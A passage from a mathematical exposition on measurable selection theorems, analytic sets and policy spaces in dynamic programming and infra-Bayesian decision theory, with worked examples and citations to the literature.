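Γ then has a measurable selection. The observations can come from any measurable space, and only the action space has to be Polish.

The proof finds a rough selection and improves it repeatedly.

1. **List.** Choose a complete metric on Y and a dense sequence y₁, y₂, …. This step uses separability.
2. **Start.** Let s₀(x) be the first yᵢ at distance less than 1 from Γ(x). The distance from yᵢ to Γ(x) is less than 1 exactly when Γ(x) meets the open ball of radius 1 around yᵢ, so this happens on a measurable set of observations. Hence s₀ is measurable.
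3. **Improve.** Suppose sₙ(x) is within 2⁻ⁿ of Γ(x). Let sₙ₊₁(x) be the first yⱼ that is within 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ of Γ(x) and within 2⁻ⁿ + 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ of sₙ(x). There is one, because some point of Γ(x) is within 2⁻ⁿ of sₙ(x) and the dense sequence comes arbitrarily close to that point. As before, sₙ₊₁ is measurable.
4. **Take the limit.** For each x, the points s₀(x), s₁(x), … form a Cauchy sequence, so they converge by completeness. The limit s(x) lies in Γ(x) because Γ(x) is closed, and s is measurable because it is a limit of measurable functions.

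The theorem fails without the assumption that the sets Γ(x) are closed. Let S be a nonmeasurable set, and let Γ(x) be the rational numbers if x lies in S and the irrational numbers if not. Both sets meet every nonempty open interval, so {x : Γ(x) meets U} is measurable for every open set U. But a measurable selection s would make S measurable, because S is the set of x for which s(x) is rational.

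It can also fail if Y is not complete. Suppose the agent sees x in [0,1] and must choose a number in [0,1], but one number is forbidden for each x. There are exactly as many Borel functions from [0,1] to itself as points in [0,1], so we can label each function with a different point and use every point. Let f_x be the function labeled x, and forbid f_x(x) after observation x.

The permitted pairs (x, a) form a separable metric space Y inside the unit square. Let Γ(x) be the set of permitted pairs whose first coordinate is x. Each Γ(x) is closed in Y. Every open subset of Y has the form U ∩ Y, where U is open in the square. Γ(x) meets U ∩ Y exactly when the vertical line at x meets U, because the line then meets U in at least an interval, and only one point on the line is forbidden. The set of such x is open, so the measurability condition holds. But every Borel policy is f_x for some x, so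 it picks the forbidden number at that x. The proof fails at step 4 because the approximations can converge to a forbidden pair.

### Best responses from a compact set of actions

Suppose the actions form a nonempty compact metric space A, and the reward r(x, a) is continuous in the action a and measurable in the observation x. Then some measurable policy takes a best action after every observation. This result is often called the measurable maximum theorem.

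Let v(x) be the greatest reward available after observing x, and let M(x) be the set of actions that earn it. The set M(x) is closed because r is continuous in a, and it is nonempty because A is also compact. Continuity also makes v measurable, since v(x) equals the supremum of the reward over a countable dense subset of A.

We still have to check the condition on open sets. For a nonempty closed subset F of A, the set M(x) meets F exactly when the greatest reward on F equals v(x). Both quantities are measurable in x, so the set of observations x for which M(x) meets F is measurable. Every open subset of A is a countable union of closed sets, so the condition holds for open sets too, and the Kuratowski–Ryll-Nardzewski theorem gives the policy.

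For example, suppose a lamp has a dial that runs from 0 to 1, and at setting a its brightness is 4a(1 − a). The agent sees a target brightness x in [0,1] and receives the reward

r(x, a) = 1 − |x − 4a(1 − a)|.

For a target x, the best settings are (1 − √(1 − x))/2 and (1 + √(1 − x))/2. For the target 0.75, these are 1/4 and 3/4. The two settings tie at every target except 1, where the only best setting is 1/2. The open interval from 0.6 to 0.8 contains a best setting exactly when x lies strictly between 0.64 and 0.96, and this set of targets is measurable.

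Always taking the lower setting is a measurable policy. An agent that takes the lower setting when x lies in S and the upper one otherwise also earns 1 every time. But if x is uniformly distributed, the probability that this agent turns the dial above 1/2 is undefined.

When the actions lie in [0,1], choosing the smallest best action is measurable, because that action is at most c exactly when the greatest reward on [0, c] equals the greatest reward on [0,1]. More general spaces may have no natural way to break ties, so the theorem's proof uses the dense sequence to choose a best action.

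If A is separable but not compact, a best action may not exist. If the supremum is finite, the agent can still come within ε of it by listing a countable dense subset of A and taking the first action on the list that comes that close. So near-optimal policies do not require the selection theorem.

With several steps, we can find a policy by working backwards, but measurability in the observation may no longer guarantee that a best action exists at every step. Suppose the agent first sets a voltage between 0 and 1 and then observes exactly that voltage, o. Whatever it does next, its reward is o if o is below 1 and 0 if o equals 1. Any second action is then a best response, but there is no best first action. If the reward is jointly continuous in the observation and the action, Berge's maximum theorem implies that v is continuous. If the distribution of the observation also varies continuously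 with the first action in the weak topology, then the expected value of v is continuous in the first action, and a best first action exists.

The selection theorem also applies when nothing is being maximised. In control theory, Γ(x) can be the set of controls that keep a system within its permitted limits when its state is x. If these sets satisfy the conditions of the theorem, there is a measurable control rule whose value at each state x is in Γ(x).

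### Nature's choice in the semidirect product

In infra-Bayesian theory, nature needs a measurable rule as well, in the set form of the semidirect product h ⋉ K. Nature picks a pair (m, b) from H and a selection s that assigns to each x a pair (sₓ, bₓ) from K(x). The resulting value of a payoff f is

∫ ( ∫ f(x, y) dsₓ(y) + bₓ ) dm(x) + b.

The outer integral requires s to be measurable. The construction also requires a single bound on all the masses and constants that s selects. Treating each constant bₓ as mass on one extra point added to Y makes s a map into finite measures, so m and s can be combined by the usual integration with kernels.

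For this to match the functional form, nature must do as well with a measurable rule as by choosing separately at each x. A measurable rule cannot do better, because every pair in K(x) gives f(x, ·) at least its worst-case value. The Kuratowski–Ryll-Nardzewski theorem shows that one can do equally well.

Fix a payoff f, and let W(x) be the set of pairs in K(x) that attain the worst case for f(x, ·). W(x) is nonempty and closed, and the pairs lie in a Polish space because the finite measures on a Polish space form a Polish space. Let F be any closed set of pairs, and suppose xₙ converges to x and every W(xₙ) meets F.

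1. Pick a pair from W(xₙ) that lies in F, for each n. Because the xₙ and x together form a compact set, the conditions on an infrakernel place all the measures in these pairs in one compact set. They also bound the constants, so a subsequence of the pairs converges.
2. The limit lies in F because F is closed. It lies in K(x) because each pair in K(xₙ) gives every payoff g at least the value K(xₙ)(g), and these values converge to K(x)(g).
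3. The limit also attains the worst case at x, because the value of the pairs and the worst-case value both converge. So W(x) meets F.

The set of x for which W(x) meets F is therefore closed. Every open set of pairs is a countable union of closed sets, so the theorem's condition holds, and nature has a measurable rule that is worst for the agent at every x.

Suppose x is uniformly distributed on [0,1], and a lamp then shows green with a probability p that nature chooses from [0.3, 0.6] after seeing x. The agent's bet pays x − 1/2 if the lamp is green and nothing otherwise. Nature chooses p = 0.6 when x is below 1/2, where the agent loses money on green, and p = 0.3 when x is above 1/2. The expected payoff is

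0.3 × 0.125 − 0.6 × 0.125 = −0.0375.

If nature had to use the same p for every x, the expected payoff would be 0.

Nature's best rule jumps at x = 1/2, even though the set of distributions it can choose from is the same for every x. A continuous rule can approach −0.0375 by changing quickly from 0.6 to 0.3, but cannot reach it. So even a theory that requires payoffs and infrakernels to be continuous must let nature use discontinuous selections to attain the worst case.

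### Michael's theorem on continuous selections

Michael's selection theorem gives a continuous selection under stronger conditions. These are lined up below with those of the Kuratowski–Ryll-Nardzewski theorem.

| | Kuratowski–Ryll-Nardzewski | Michael |
|---|---|---|
| Space of x | any measurable space | a paracompact space, such as any metric space |
| Space that contains the sets Γ(x) | Polish | Banach |
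| Each Γ(x) | nonempty and closed | nonempty, closed and convex |
| For open U, the set {x : Γ(x) meets U} | measurable | open |
| Selection | measurable | continuous |

In the lamp example, nature's worst choices are {0.6} for x below 1/2, {0.3} for x above 1/2, and the whole interval [0.3, 0.6] at x = 1/2. These sets are closed and convex. They meet the open interval (0.4, 0.5) only at x = 1/2, and the set {1/2} is measurable but not open. Michael's theorem therefore does not apply, and no continuous selection exists.

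A continuous choice may also be impossible when the set of best responses is not convex. Suppose the agent observes a compass heading and must choose a heading whose double is the one it observed. There are always two correct answers, 180 degrees apart. If the agent's answer varies continuously while the observed heading turns through a full circle, the answer turns through only half a circle, so the agent ends up with a different answer to the same observation. A measurable rule can choose the answer that is at least 0 and less than 180 degrees.

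The infra-Bayesian proofs use Michael's theorem to construct payoffs. One is the payoff k from the earlier bound for payoffs f and g that differ by at most δ on a compact set C. It has to equal g on C and stay within δ of f and within ‖f − g‖ of g. The proof sets Γ(x) to {g(x)} on C and, elsewhere, to the interval of values that meet both distance limits, which is nonempty because it contains f(x). It then checks three cases for a sequence xₙ converging to x, depending on whether x and the xₙ lie in C, and applies the theorem.

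This use of the theorem is a convenience, because our earlier proof defined k explicitly and needed no selection theorem.

Another step uses Tietze's extension theorem to show that the intersection of two supports B and B′ is again a support. The theorem extends a bounded continuous function from a closed set to the whole space without exceeding its bounds. It follows from Michael's theorem if we let Γ(x) be the single given value on the closed set and the full range of permitted values elsewhere. If f and g agree on the intersection, the function that equals f on B and g on B′ is continuous, so we can extend it to a payoff e on the whole space. Then h(f) = h(e) because B is a support, and h(e) = h(g) because B′ is one.

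## What does descriptive set theory add when no Borel choice exists?

The measurable maximum theorem assumes that the reward varies continuously with the action. If the reward is only Borel measurable and there are uncountably many actions, there may be no Borel policy that is close to optimal after every observation. Descriptive set theory solves this problem with a larger class of policies, all regular enough to have expected rewards.

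### A one-step problem with no good Borel policy

Suppose the agent observes x in [0,1], chooses an action a in [0,1], and receives a reward of 1 if (x, a) is in a Borel set B and 0 otherwise. The projection of B is the set of x for which (x, a) is in B for some action a. The value function, which gives the best available reward for each x, is the indicator of this projection. Some Borel sets have projections that are not Borel, and then the value function is not Borel either.

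Luzin found a concrete example. Every irrational x between 0 and 1 has exactly one expansion

x = 1/(n₁ + 1/(n₂ + 1/(n₃ + …)))

with positive whole numbers n₁, n₂, …, so a single reading encodes an infinite sequence of counts. Every a > 0 has exactly one binary expansion with infinitely many ones, so an action encodes an infinite set of positions. The agent receives 1 if each count at a chosen position divides the count at the next chosen position. If the counts are 1, 2, 3, …, it can choose the positions of 1, 2, 4, 8, …. If they are the primes 2, 3, 5, …, every answer is wrong. Checking an answer takes only countably many divisions, so B is Borel, but Luzin proved that the set of x with a right answer is not.

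In this problem, every Borel policy misses an available reward after at least one observation. The observations after which the policy earns 1 form a Borel subset of the projection. Since the projection isn't Borel, it also contains an x after which the policy earns 0. The example depends on infinite precision, because if the agent rounded x to a fixed number of digits, there would be finitely many observations and every policy would be Borel.

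There may be no good Borel policy even when the value function is constant. Some Borel sets B project onto all of [0,1] but do not contain the graph of any Borel function from [0,1] to [0,1]. We can build one as follows.

1. Take two disjoint sets C₀ and C₁ whose complements are projections of Borel sets, such that no Borel set contains all of C₀ and misses all of C₁. Such pairs exist.
2. Choose a Borel set B₀ that projects onto the complement of C₀ and uses only actions below 1/2. Choose a Borel set B₁ that projects onto the complement of C₁ and uses only actions from 1/2 upwards. Let B be their union. Every x lies outside C₀ or outside C₁, so B projects onto [0,1].
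3. If a Borel policy always chose an action in B, it would choose an action of at least 1/2 everywhere on C₀ and below 1/2 everywhere on C₁. The set of x with an action of at least 1/2 would then be a Borel set that contains C₀ and misses C₁, which is impossible.

Randomising does not help, because a theorem of Blackwell and Ryll-Nardzewski implies that if some Borel kernel assigned positive probability to the set of winning actions after every x, then B would contain the graph of a Borel function.

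*The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (Light, 2023) attributes the one-step example with a non-Borel value function to David Blackwell's 1965 work. *Alternative Theoretical Frameworks for Finite Horizon Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimal Control* (Shreve and Bertsekas, 1978) also credits Blackwell with showing that there may be no policy that is near-optimal everywhere. Borel sets that contain no Borel graph were already known. In the abstract of a 1968 paper, reproduced in Celebratio Mathematica, Blackwell credits them to Novikoff, Sierpiński and Addison, and cites his own 1965 paper for their relevance to dynamic programming.

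Blackwell's approach also gave a positive result, which Strauch later refined. For any fixed distribution p of the initial state and every ε > 0, there is a Borel policy within ε of optimal for all initial states outside a set of p-probability zero. Shreve and Bertsekas object that p is often unknown, or changes when a system runs repeatedly, and the agent would then have to compute a new policy.

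### Analytic sets

In 1905 Lebesgue claimed that projections of Borel sets are Borel. About a decade later Suslin found the mistake. Lebesgue had assumed that projecting the intersection of a decreasing sequence of sets gives the intersection of their projections. This is false for the rectangles [0,1] × (0, 1/n), which all project onto [0,1] although their intersection is empty. The assumption is true if the actions available at each x form compact sets, because a decreasing sequence of nonempty compact sets has a common point.

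Suslin's discovery led to the study of analytic sets, the images of Borel sets under Borel maps. Every analytic set is a projection of a Borel set. Countable unions and intersections of analytic sets are analytic, but the complement of an analytic set may not be. Suslin proved that a set is Borel exactly when it and its complement are both analytic.

A diagonal argument shows that some analytic sets are not Borel. Let X be the space of infinite sequences of natural numbers. There is an analytic set U ⊆ X × X such that every analytic subset of X equals {x : (y, x) ∈ U} for some y. The set of all x with (x, x) ∈ U is analytic. If it were Borel, its complement would be analytic and would equal {x : (y, x) ∈ U} for some y. Taking x = y, we would then have (y, y) ∈ U exactly when (y, y) ∉ U, which is a contradiction.

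Compactness again prevents some of these problems. By a theorem of Arsenin and Kunugui, if the winning actions for each x form a countable union of compact sets, then the projection of B is Borel and some Borel policy wins wherever winning is possible. This theorem requires the observations to come from a standard Borel space. *Nonexistence of measurable optimal selections* (1992) constructs an upper semicontinuous one-day problem with a compact set of actions and a best action in every state, but no Borel policy that always chooses one. The example uses a non-Borel function with a Borel graph. No such function exists between standard Borel spaces, so the state space, though a separable metric space, cannot be standard Borel.

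Analytic sets are useful for decisions because they are universally measurable. Let A be a nonempty analytic set in a Polish space and μ any distribution on that space. Some continuous map f sends the infinite sequences of natural numbers onto A, and we use it to find large compact subsets of A.

1. **Limit the counts.** As b₁ grows, the images f(n) of sequences with n₁ ≤ b₁ fill up A. We can therefore choose b₁ so that these images have outer measure within ε/2 of the outer measure of A. We then choose b₂ so that also requiring n₂ ≤ b₂ loses at most another ε/4, and continue in this way.
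2. **Take the image.** The sequences that satisfy all the limits form a compact set, so their image K is a compact subset of A.
3. **Compare the probabilities.** Let Aₖ be the image of the sequences that satisfy the first k limits. A point in the closure of every Aₖ is a limit of points f(n) whose sequences n satisfy more and more of the limits. A subsequence of these sequences converges, so the point lies in K. Hence K is the intersection of these closures, and μ(K) is at least the outer measure of A minus ε.

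The union of such compact sets for ε = 1, 1/2, 1/3, … is a Borel subset of A whose probability equals the outer measure of A. So A lies between two Borel sets of equal probability. The perforated interval is not universally measurable, so it is not analytic.

### The Jankov–von Neumann theorem

Let X and Y be standard Borel spaces and B an analytic subset of X × Y. The Jankov–von Neumann theorem gives a Y-valued function s on the projection of B to X such that (x, s(x)) lies in B for every x in the projection. The function is analytically measurable, meaning measurable with respect to the σ-algebra that the analytic sets generate, and therefore universally measurable. Unlike the Kuratowski–Ryll-Nardzewski theorem, this theorem does not require the set of permitted actions at each x to be closed, but s may not be Borel.

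The proof picks the first suitable sequence of natural numbers in dictionary order. A continuous map f = (f₁, f₂) sends the sequences of natural numbers onto B. For each x in the projection, the sequences n with f₁(n) = x form a nonempty closed set. From these we choose the smallest first term, then the smallest second term given the first, and so on. Because the set is closed, it contains the resulting sequence n, and we let s(x) = f₂(n). The first k terms of n take given values exactly when x lies in one analytic set and outside countably many others, so s is analytically measurable.

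In the one-step problem, this gives a policy that earns 1 at every observation where some action earns 1. Its expected reward under any distribution μ of observations is the μ-probability of the projection.

The theorem also explains Blackwell's result for a fixed distribution. For any distribution, a universally measurable policy agrees with some Borel policy on a Borel set of probability one. An agent that knows the distribution of x can therefore switch to this Borel policy without losing expected reward. *On the Bellman equation in recursive stochastic dynamic programming* (2026) uses the same fact about agreement with probability one for the value functions described below.

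An agent restricted to Borel policies may earn 0 if nature can choose any distribution of x. Suppose B projects onto [0,1] but does not contain the graph of any Borel function on [0,1]. If the agent commits to a Borel policy first, nature can put all probability on an x where the policy earns 0. If nature commits first, some Borel policy earns 1 with probability one. With universally measurable policies, the agent can earn 1 whoever commits first, so the difference comes entirely from the restriction to Borel policies.

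### Dynamic programming with semianalytic functions

When a problem has several steps, the value function of each step becomes part of the payoff for the step before. The agent must therefore average this function and maximise again, even if it is not Borel. A function f is upper semianalytic if the set {x : f(x) > c} is analytic for every number c. Every Borel function is upper semianalytic, and the value functions remain upper semianalytic as the agent works backwards from the last step, for three reasons.

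- **Maximising over actions.** Let h be upper semianalytic and v(x) = sup_a h(x, a). Then v(x) > c exactly when h(x, a) > c for some a. The set {v > c} is therefore a projection of an analytic set, which is analytic.
- **Averaging over the next state.** If f is bounded and upper semianalytic and K is a Borel kernel, then ∫f dK(x) is an upper semianalytic function of x.
- **Adding the current reward.** The sum of two bounded upper semianalytic functions is upper semianalytic.

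In *Mathematical Issues in Dynamic Programming*, Bertsekas and Shreve state the theory for costs, where the corresponding functions are lower semianalytic, meaning that {f < c} is analytic for every c. Every such function, they note, is the optimal cost in some one-step problem with a Borel cost function, so no smaller class of functions would be enough.

In *The Optimal Reward Operator in Dynamic Programming* (1974), Blackwell, Freedman and Orkin proved that the optimal reward over n moves is semianalytic if the reward function is. For every ε > 0, they also found an analytically measurable strategy within ε of optimal at every initial state. Shreve and Bertsekas explain that this work covered maximisation problems with nonnegative rewards, or equivalently minimisation problems with nonpositive costs. They extended the theory to other costs and allowed all universally measurable policies.

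The larger class of universally measurable functions is needed because the agent's second action depends on the second state, which depends on the first action. The second action is therefore a composition of functions, and composing two analytically measurable functions may not give an analytically measurable one. Composing two universally measurable functions always gives a universally measurable one. Suppose g maps X to Y and is universally measurable, and E is a universally measurable subset of Y. For any distribution μ of x, E lies between two Borel sets that contain g(x) with equal probability. The set of x with g(x) in E therefore lies between two universally measurable sets of equal μ-probability. Since this holds for every μ, the set is universally measurable.

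Composition also matters when choosing an action that attains the optimal cost v(x). Shreve and Bertsekas first use the Jankov–von Neumann theorem to choose an action that costs at most b for each pair (x, b) where such an action exists, then set b = v(x). This composition is universally measurable and gives a best action for every x that has one.

For bounded costs and finitely many steps, the results of Bertsekas and Shreve are as follows.

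| Policies | Within ε of optimal | Exactly optimal, if every step has a best action |
|---|---|---|
| Borel | outside a set of initial states with probability zero under a given distribution | outside such a set |
| Analytically measurable | at every initial state | no stronger result known to them than for Borel policies |
| Universally measurable | at every initial state | at every initial state |

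Bertsekas and Shreve show that, for any single initial state, every universally measurable policy has a Borel policy with the same expected cost, so the larger class brings no improvement. In the one-step problem, for instance, an agent that knows x in advance can always take one fixed winning action. The larger class helps only when one policy has to work for uncountably many initial states.

Light covers agents that run forever and discount future rewards by a factor β. Let T be the operator that takes a guess at the value function and returns the best sum of the current reward and the discounted expected value of the guess at the next state. Applying T to any two guesses reduces the distance between them to at most β times what it was. Bounded upper semianalytic functions form a complete space under the supremum distance, and T maps this space to itself. By the Banach fixed-point theorem,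 T therefore has exactly one fixed point in this space, the true value function. For every ε > 0, some policy that depends only on the current state is within ε of optimal from every state.

One could also avoid measurability conditions by using outer integrals, which exist for all functions. However, Bertsekas and Shreve warn that two natural definitions of the outer integral can give the same policy different costs.

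### Worst cases that compose over time

In *Arbitrage and duality in nondominated discrete-time models*, Bouchard and Nutz (2013) apply this theory to a market in which nature chooses the distribution of prices. After each history ω of t steps, nature may choose any distribution in a nonempty convex set 𝒫ₜ(ω) for the next observation. They assume that the graph of 𝒫ₜ, the set of pairs (ω, P) with P in 𝒫ₜ(ω), is analytic. By the Jankov–von Neumann theorem, there is then a universally measurable kernel that selects a distribution in 𝒫ₜ(ω) for every ω. Composing the kernels for successive steps gives a distribution over complete histories.

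For a bounded payoff f, we can compute the worst case backwards. Let V_T = f, where T is the final time, and let

Vₜ(ω) = inf { ∫Vₜ₊₁(ω, y) dP(y) : P in 𝒫ₜ(ω) }.

If f is lower semianalytic, so is every Vₜ, and V₀ is the worst-case expectation over all the distributions that nature can build from its kernels. Every such distribution gives an expectation of at least V₀. Conversely, for every ε > 0, the selection theorem lets nature come within ε/T of the infimum at each of the T steps, and so within ε of V₀ in total.

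As in the earlier example with counts, a worst distribution may not exist. Bouchard and Nutz, who work with suprema, give the same sufficient condition for existence as before: a bounded continuous payoff and a weakly compact set of distributions.

In *Constructing Sublinear Expectations on Path Space*, Nutz and van Handel (2012) prove a similar result for continuous paths. The agent can stop and re-evaluate its payoff at a random time that depends on the path so far. They assume that the graphs are analytic, and make two further assumptions about nature's choices.

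- **Invariance.** If nature may use a distribution from the start, it may continue with the corresponding conditional distributions later.
- **Stability under pasting.** Nature may follow one permitted distribution up to the stopping time and then switch to any measurable choice of permitted continuations.

Under these conditions, finding the worst cases at a later time and then taking their worst case at an earlier time gives the same result as finding the worst case at the earlier time directly. This equality, called the tower property, holds for every path.

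The earlier detector example shows why pasting matters. A beep followed by a green lamp has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 under A and 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175 under B, so a bet that pays 1 on this outcome has worst-case expectation 0.175. Taking the worst case at each step separately gives 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. Stability under pasting requires us to add a distribution that combines the beep probability from B with the green probability from A. Both calculations then give 0.1, but only because the agent now includes a distribution it had excluded.

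Nutz and van Handel also show that they cannot avoid semianalytic functions. Even in a fairly regular model of uncertain volatility, the conditional worst-case expectation of a Borel payoff may not be Borel, and may remain non-Borel however we change it on a set that has probability zero under every distribution nature can choose.

### Analytic graphs and infrakernels

Infrakernels instead make worst cases compose through continuity and shared compact almost-supports. The two approaches differ in what they allow and what they guarantee.

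| | Sets with analytic graphs | Infrakernels, original definition |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | include indicators of all Borel events | bounded and continuous |
| A switch that turns on at brightness 0.5 | allowed | excluded |
| Total ignorance about a count | allowed | excluded |
| Worst choice for a given payoff | may not exist | always exists |
| Worst-case value as a function of x | universally measurable | continuous |
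| Plans made earlier | remain consistent if nature's set is stable under pasting | remain consistent because updates keep track of payoffs elsewhere |

An infra-Bayesian agent can keep A and B in the detector example without adding a third distribution. If the payoff after silence is 0, then after a beep the agent values the bet on green at 0.7. Multiplying this by the normalising factor 0.25 gives 0.175, the original worst-case expectation. However, the agent's updated beliefs need added constants and measures with total mass other than 1, while the theory with analytic graphs uses only ordinary distributions.

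Continuity is especially useful when the agent and nature take turns. By Berge's maximum theorem, a continuous worst-case value stays continuous when the agent maximises over a compact set of actions, so maximising and minimising can alternate for any finite number of steps. In contrast, minimising and then maximising a semianalytic function can produce a function that is not semianalytic.

Suppose the agent observes x and chooses a, and nature then chooses z, all in [0,1]. The agent receives 0 if (x, a, z) lies in a Borel set D and 1 otherwise. An action a is safe at x if no z puts the triple in D. The pairs (x, a) for which a is safe at x form the complement of an analytic set, and the agent can guarantee 1 exactly when x lies in the projection of this complement. The usual axioms of set theory do not decide whether every such projection is Lebesgue measurable. In Gödel's constructible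 universe, a model of these axioms, some are not measurable. If the projection is not measurable and x is uniformly distributed, the agent's best guaranteed reward has no expectation.

An additional axiom, analytic determinacy, rules this out. It states that in every infinite two-player game of perfect information whose winning plays form an analytic set, one player has a winning strategy. *On Strategic Measures and Optimality Properties in Discrete-Time Stochastic Control* (2022) uses this axiom to extend its results on near-optimal policies to a class of minimax control problems. Some researchers in robust finance assume projective determinacy, a stronger axiom that covers more complicated games. *Borel selection of dominating hyperplanes* (2026) cites examples by Carassus and Ferhoune (2024) and by Boistard, Carassus and Issaoui (2025).

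Two recent papers on robust control avoid the problem by assuming continuity. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026), the agent chooses from a compact set of distributions over actions, and its worst-case value varies continuously with the state and this choice. Berge's theorem and measurable selection then give a Borel policy that attains the best guaranteed value. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) allows the states, actions and disturbances to form general Borel spaces, but requires the next state to depend continuously on all three. It obtains an optimal deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. It also assumes that the set of permitted state–action pairs contains the graph of a measurable function. If that set is the B constructed from C₀ and C₁, it doesn't contain the graph of any Borel function.

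## What happens to the space of policies when there are uncountably many histories?

When an agent has finitely many actions and countably many possible finite histories, its deterministic policies form a compact metrizable space. If observations take values in [0,1], there are uncountably many histories, and no compact topology on the measurable deterministic policies makes every expected reward continuous. Such a topology does exist if we include randomised policies and treat policies as equal when they differ only on a set of observations with probability zero. Treating these policies as equal is harmless in an ordinary environment, but it can matter when a predictor inspects the policy.

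Infra-Bayesian theory uses the compact case to handle such predictors. A hypothesis maps each policy to the set of pairs (m, b) from which nature can choose. With finitely many observations, the distance between two policies is γᵗ, as it is for histories, but t is now the length of the shortest history after which the policies act differently. The theory requires nearby policies to map to sets that are close in Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from a point of either set to the other set. It compares only pairs up to a fixed size, because the full sets are unbounded.

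Since the space of policies is compact, this continuity is uniform: for every ε > 0, there is a time such that changing only the policy's actions after that time moves nature's set by at most ε. The proof that a best policy exists uses the condition, as does the proof that a hypothesis is fully determined by its values on policies that specify actions only up to a finite time.

When observations are counts, there are still only countably many histories, but this metric no longer makes the space of policies compact. If πₙ differs from a fixed policy only in its response to a first count of n, then the policies π₀, π₁, … are all the same distance from one another, so no subsequence converges. We can instead list the histories as h₁, h₂, … and give a disagreement at hₖ the weight 2⁻ᵏ, which makes the space compact again.

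The worst-case reward may then be discontinuous in the policy. Suppose betting green gives a reward of 1, betting red gives 0, and nature can choose any count. A policy that bets red at count n and green at every other count has a worst-case reward of 0. As n grows, these policies converge to "always green", which has a worst-case reward of 1. The worst-case reward can only jump upwards in the limit, so a best policy still exists.

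### Policies that read one binary digit

Suppose the agent sees a single reading x in [0,1] and bets on green or red, so a policy is a function from readings to bets. In the product topology, policies converge when their bets converge at every reading. The space of all policies is compact by Tychonoff's theorem, but it is not metrizable. In a metrizable space, each policy π has a countable list of neighbourhoods such that every neighbourhood of π contains one on the list. Here, each neighbourhood of π contains all the policies that agree with π at some finite set of readings. Countably many finite sets cannot cover [0,1], so for any countable list, some reading x is in none of these sets. The policies that agree with π at x then form a neighbourhood of π that contains no neighbourhood on the list.

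As a result, a sequence of policies may have no convergent subsequence. Let πₙ bet green when the n-th binary digit of x is 1 and red when it is 0. For any subsequence of these policies, we can choose an x whose digits at the corresponding positions alternate between 0 and 1. The bets at this x then alternate between red and green, so the subsequence does not converge.

Compactness still guarantees a cluster point, a policy π that agrees with infinitely many πₙ at any finite set of readings. But π cannot be measurable:

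1. If x and y differ in only finitely many digits, πₙ(x) = πₙ(y) for all large n, so π(x) = π(y).
2. Unless x has two binary expansions, every digit of 1 − x is the opposite of the corresponding digit of x, so π bets differently at x and 1 − x.
3. Let x be uniformly distributed, which makes its digits independent fair coin tosses. If π were measurable, step 1 and Kolmogorov's zero-one law would make its probability of betting green 0 or 1. Step 2 would make it 1/2.

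As n grows, however, the joint distribution of the reading and the bet converges weakly to that of a uniform reading and an independent fair coin. On any interval of readings that share their first m digits, πₙ bets green exactly half the time for every n > m. For example, for every n ≥ 3, the probability that x lies between 1/4 and 1/2 and the agent bets green is 1/8. For any bounded measurable reward, the expected reward of πₙ converges to the expected reward of betting by a fair coin toss.

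No measurable deterministic policy has the same expected rewards as flipping the coin, because it would have to bet green on exactly half of every interval. This is impossible by Lebesgue's density theorem, which implies that any measurable set of positive length fills almost all of some small interval.

*Average Continuous Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2008) justifies randomised controls by claiming that, in general, no topology makes the set of deterministic controls compact. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the topology whose only open sets are the empty set and the whole space is always compact. However, the digit policies show that no compact topology makes all expected rewards continuous.

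### Aumann's theorem

An agent that randomises over policies draws π from some distribution and then sees a history x. For the probability of its action to be defined, the evaluation map, which takes the pair (π, x) to the action π(x), should be measurable. Aumann proved in *Borel Structures for Function Spaces* (1961) that no σ-algebra on the set of all Borel functions from [0,1] to [0,1] makes evaluation measurable. The same is true with only two actions, even if every set of policies counts as measurable.

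The proof uses the number of steps needed to build a Borel set from intervals, where each step takes complements and countable unions. Every Borel set takes some countable ordinal number of steps, but no single countable ordinal is enough for all of them.

1. Suppose the set of pairs (π, x) with π(x) = green were measurable. We could then build it from rectangles in α steps, for some countable ordinal α.
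2. Fix a policy π and carry out the same construction for that policy alone. This builds the set of readings where π bets green, in a number of steps with a bound that depends only on α.
3. Every Borel subset of [0,1] is the set where some Borel policy bets green. One bound would therefore hold for all Borel sets, which is impossible.

If evaluation is not measurable, the probability of a bet can depend on the order in which we average. Under the continuum hypothesis, we can well-order the numbers in [0,1] so that each has only countably many predecessors. Let the policy πₜ bet green on reading x exactly when x comes before t in this order. Each πₜ is Borel, because it bets green at only countably many readings. Suppose we draw t and x independently from the uniform distribution. If we average over x first, the probability of a green bet is 0, but if we average over t first, it is 1, because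 all but countably many t come after any given x.

By the theorem, there is no measurable space of all Borel policies on which every distribution gives a well-defined random action. But Aumann shows that any countable set of Borel policies has a σ-algebra with this property, so an agent can still toss a coin to choose between two of them. The problem also doesn't arise when the observations are counts, because a policy is then just a sequence of actions.

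### Random seeds

In 1964 Aumann proposed randomising over a seed instead. The agent draws a number ω uniformly from [0,1] and takes the action f(ω, x), where f is jointly measurable. This requirement excludes the example with the transfinite order.

A seed ω drawn uniformly from [0, 1] is enough to reproduce any randomised policy. For example, to bet green with probability p(x), the agent bets green when ω < p(x). *A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory* (Heunen, Kammar and colleagues, 2017) uses the general result that every kernel into the real line comes from a measurable function of a uniform seed and the input. The result also covers actions from any standard Borel space, because they can be encoded as real numbers.

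No single f can yield every Borel policy as its seed varies, because steps 1 and 2 of Aumann's proof also apply to f. This limitation does not reduce the expected reward an agent can achieve in an ordinary environment, where expected reward depends only on the kernel.

Different ways of using the seed can also produce the same kernel. Suppose one agent bets green when ω < 1/2, whatever the reading x, and another bets green when the fractional part of x + ω is below 1/2. At each reading, both bet green with probability 1/2. But with a fixed seed, the first agent always makes the same bet at 0.1 and 0.6, while the second always makes opposite bets. A predictor that runs the agent at both readings with the same seed can detect this difference, but an environment that shows the agent only one reading cannot.

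Seeds also cannot supply an independent fair coin for every possible reading. If the bets at different readings were independent, the share of green bets in any interval would have variance zero. For almost every seed, the agent would then bet green on exactly half of every interval, which we have already seen is impossible.

### Kernels under a reference measure

Another approach fixes a distribution μ of readings and represents each randomised policy by the joint distribution of reading and action. These joint distributions are called Young measures. As Saldi and Yüksel (2025), in *Kernel Mean Embedding Topology*, explain, kernels Kₙ converge to K in the Young topology when

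∫∫ f(x, a) Kₙ(x)(da) dμ(x) → ∫∫ f(x, a) K(x)(da) dμ(x)

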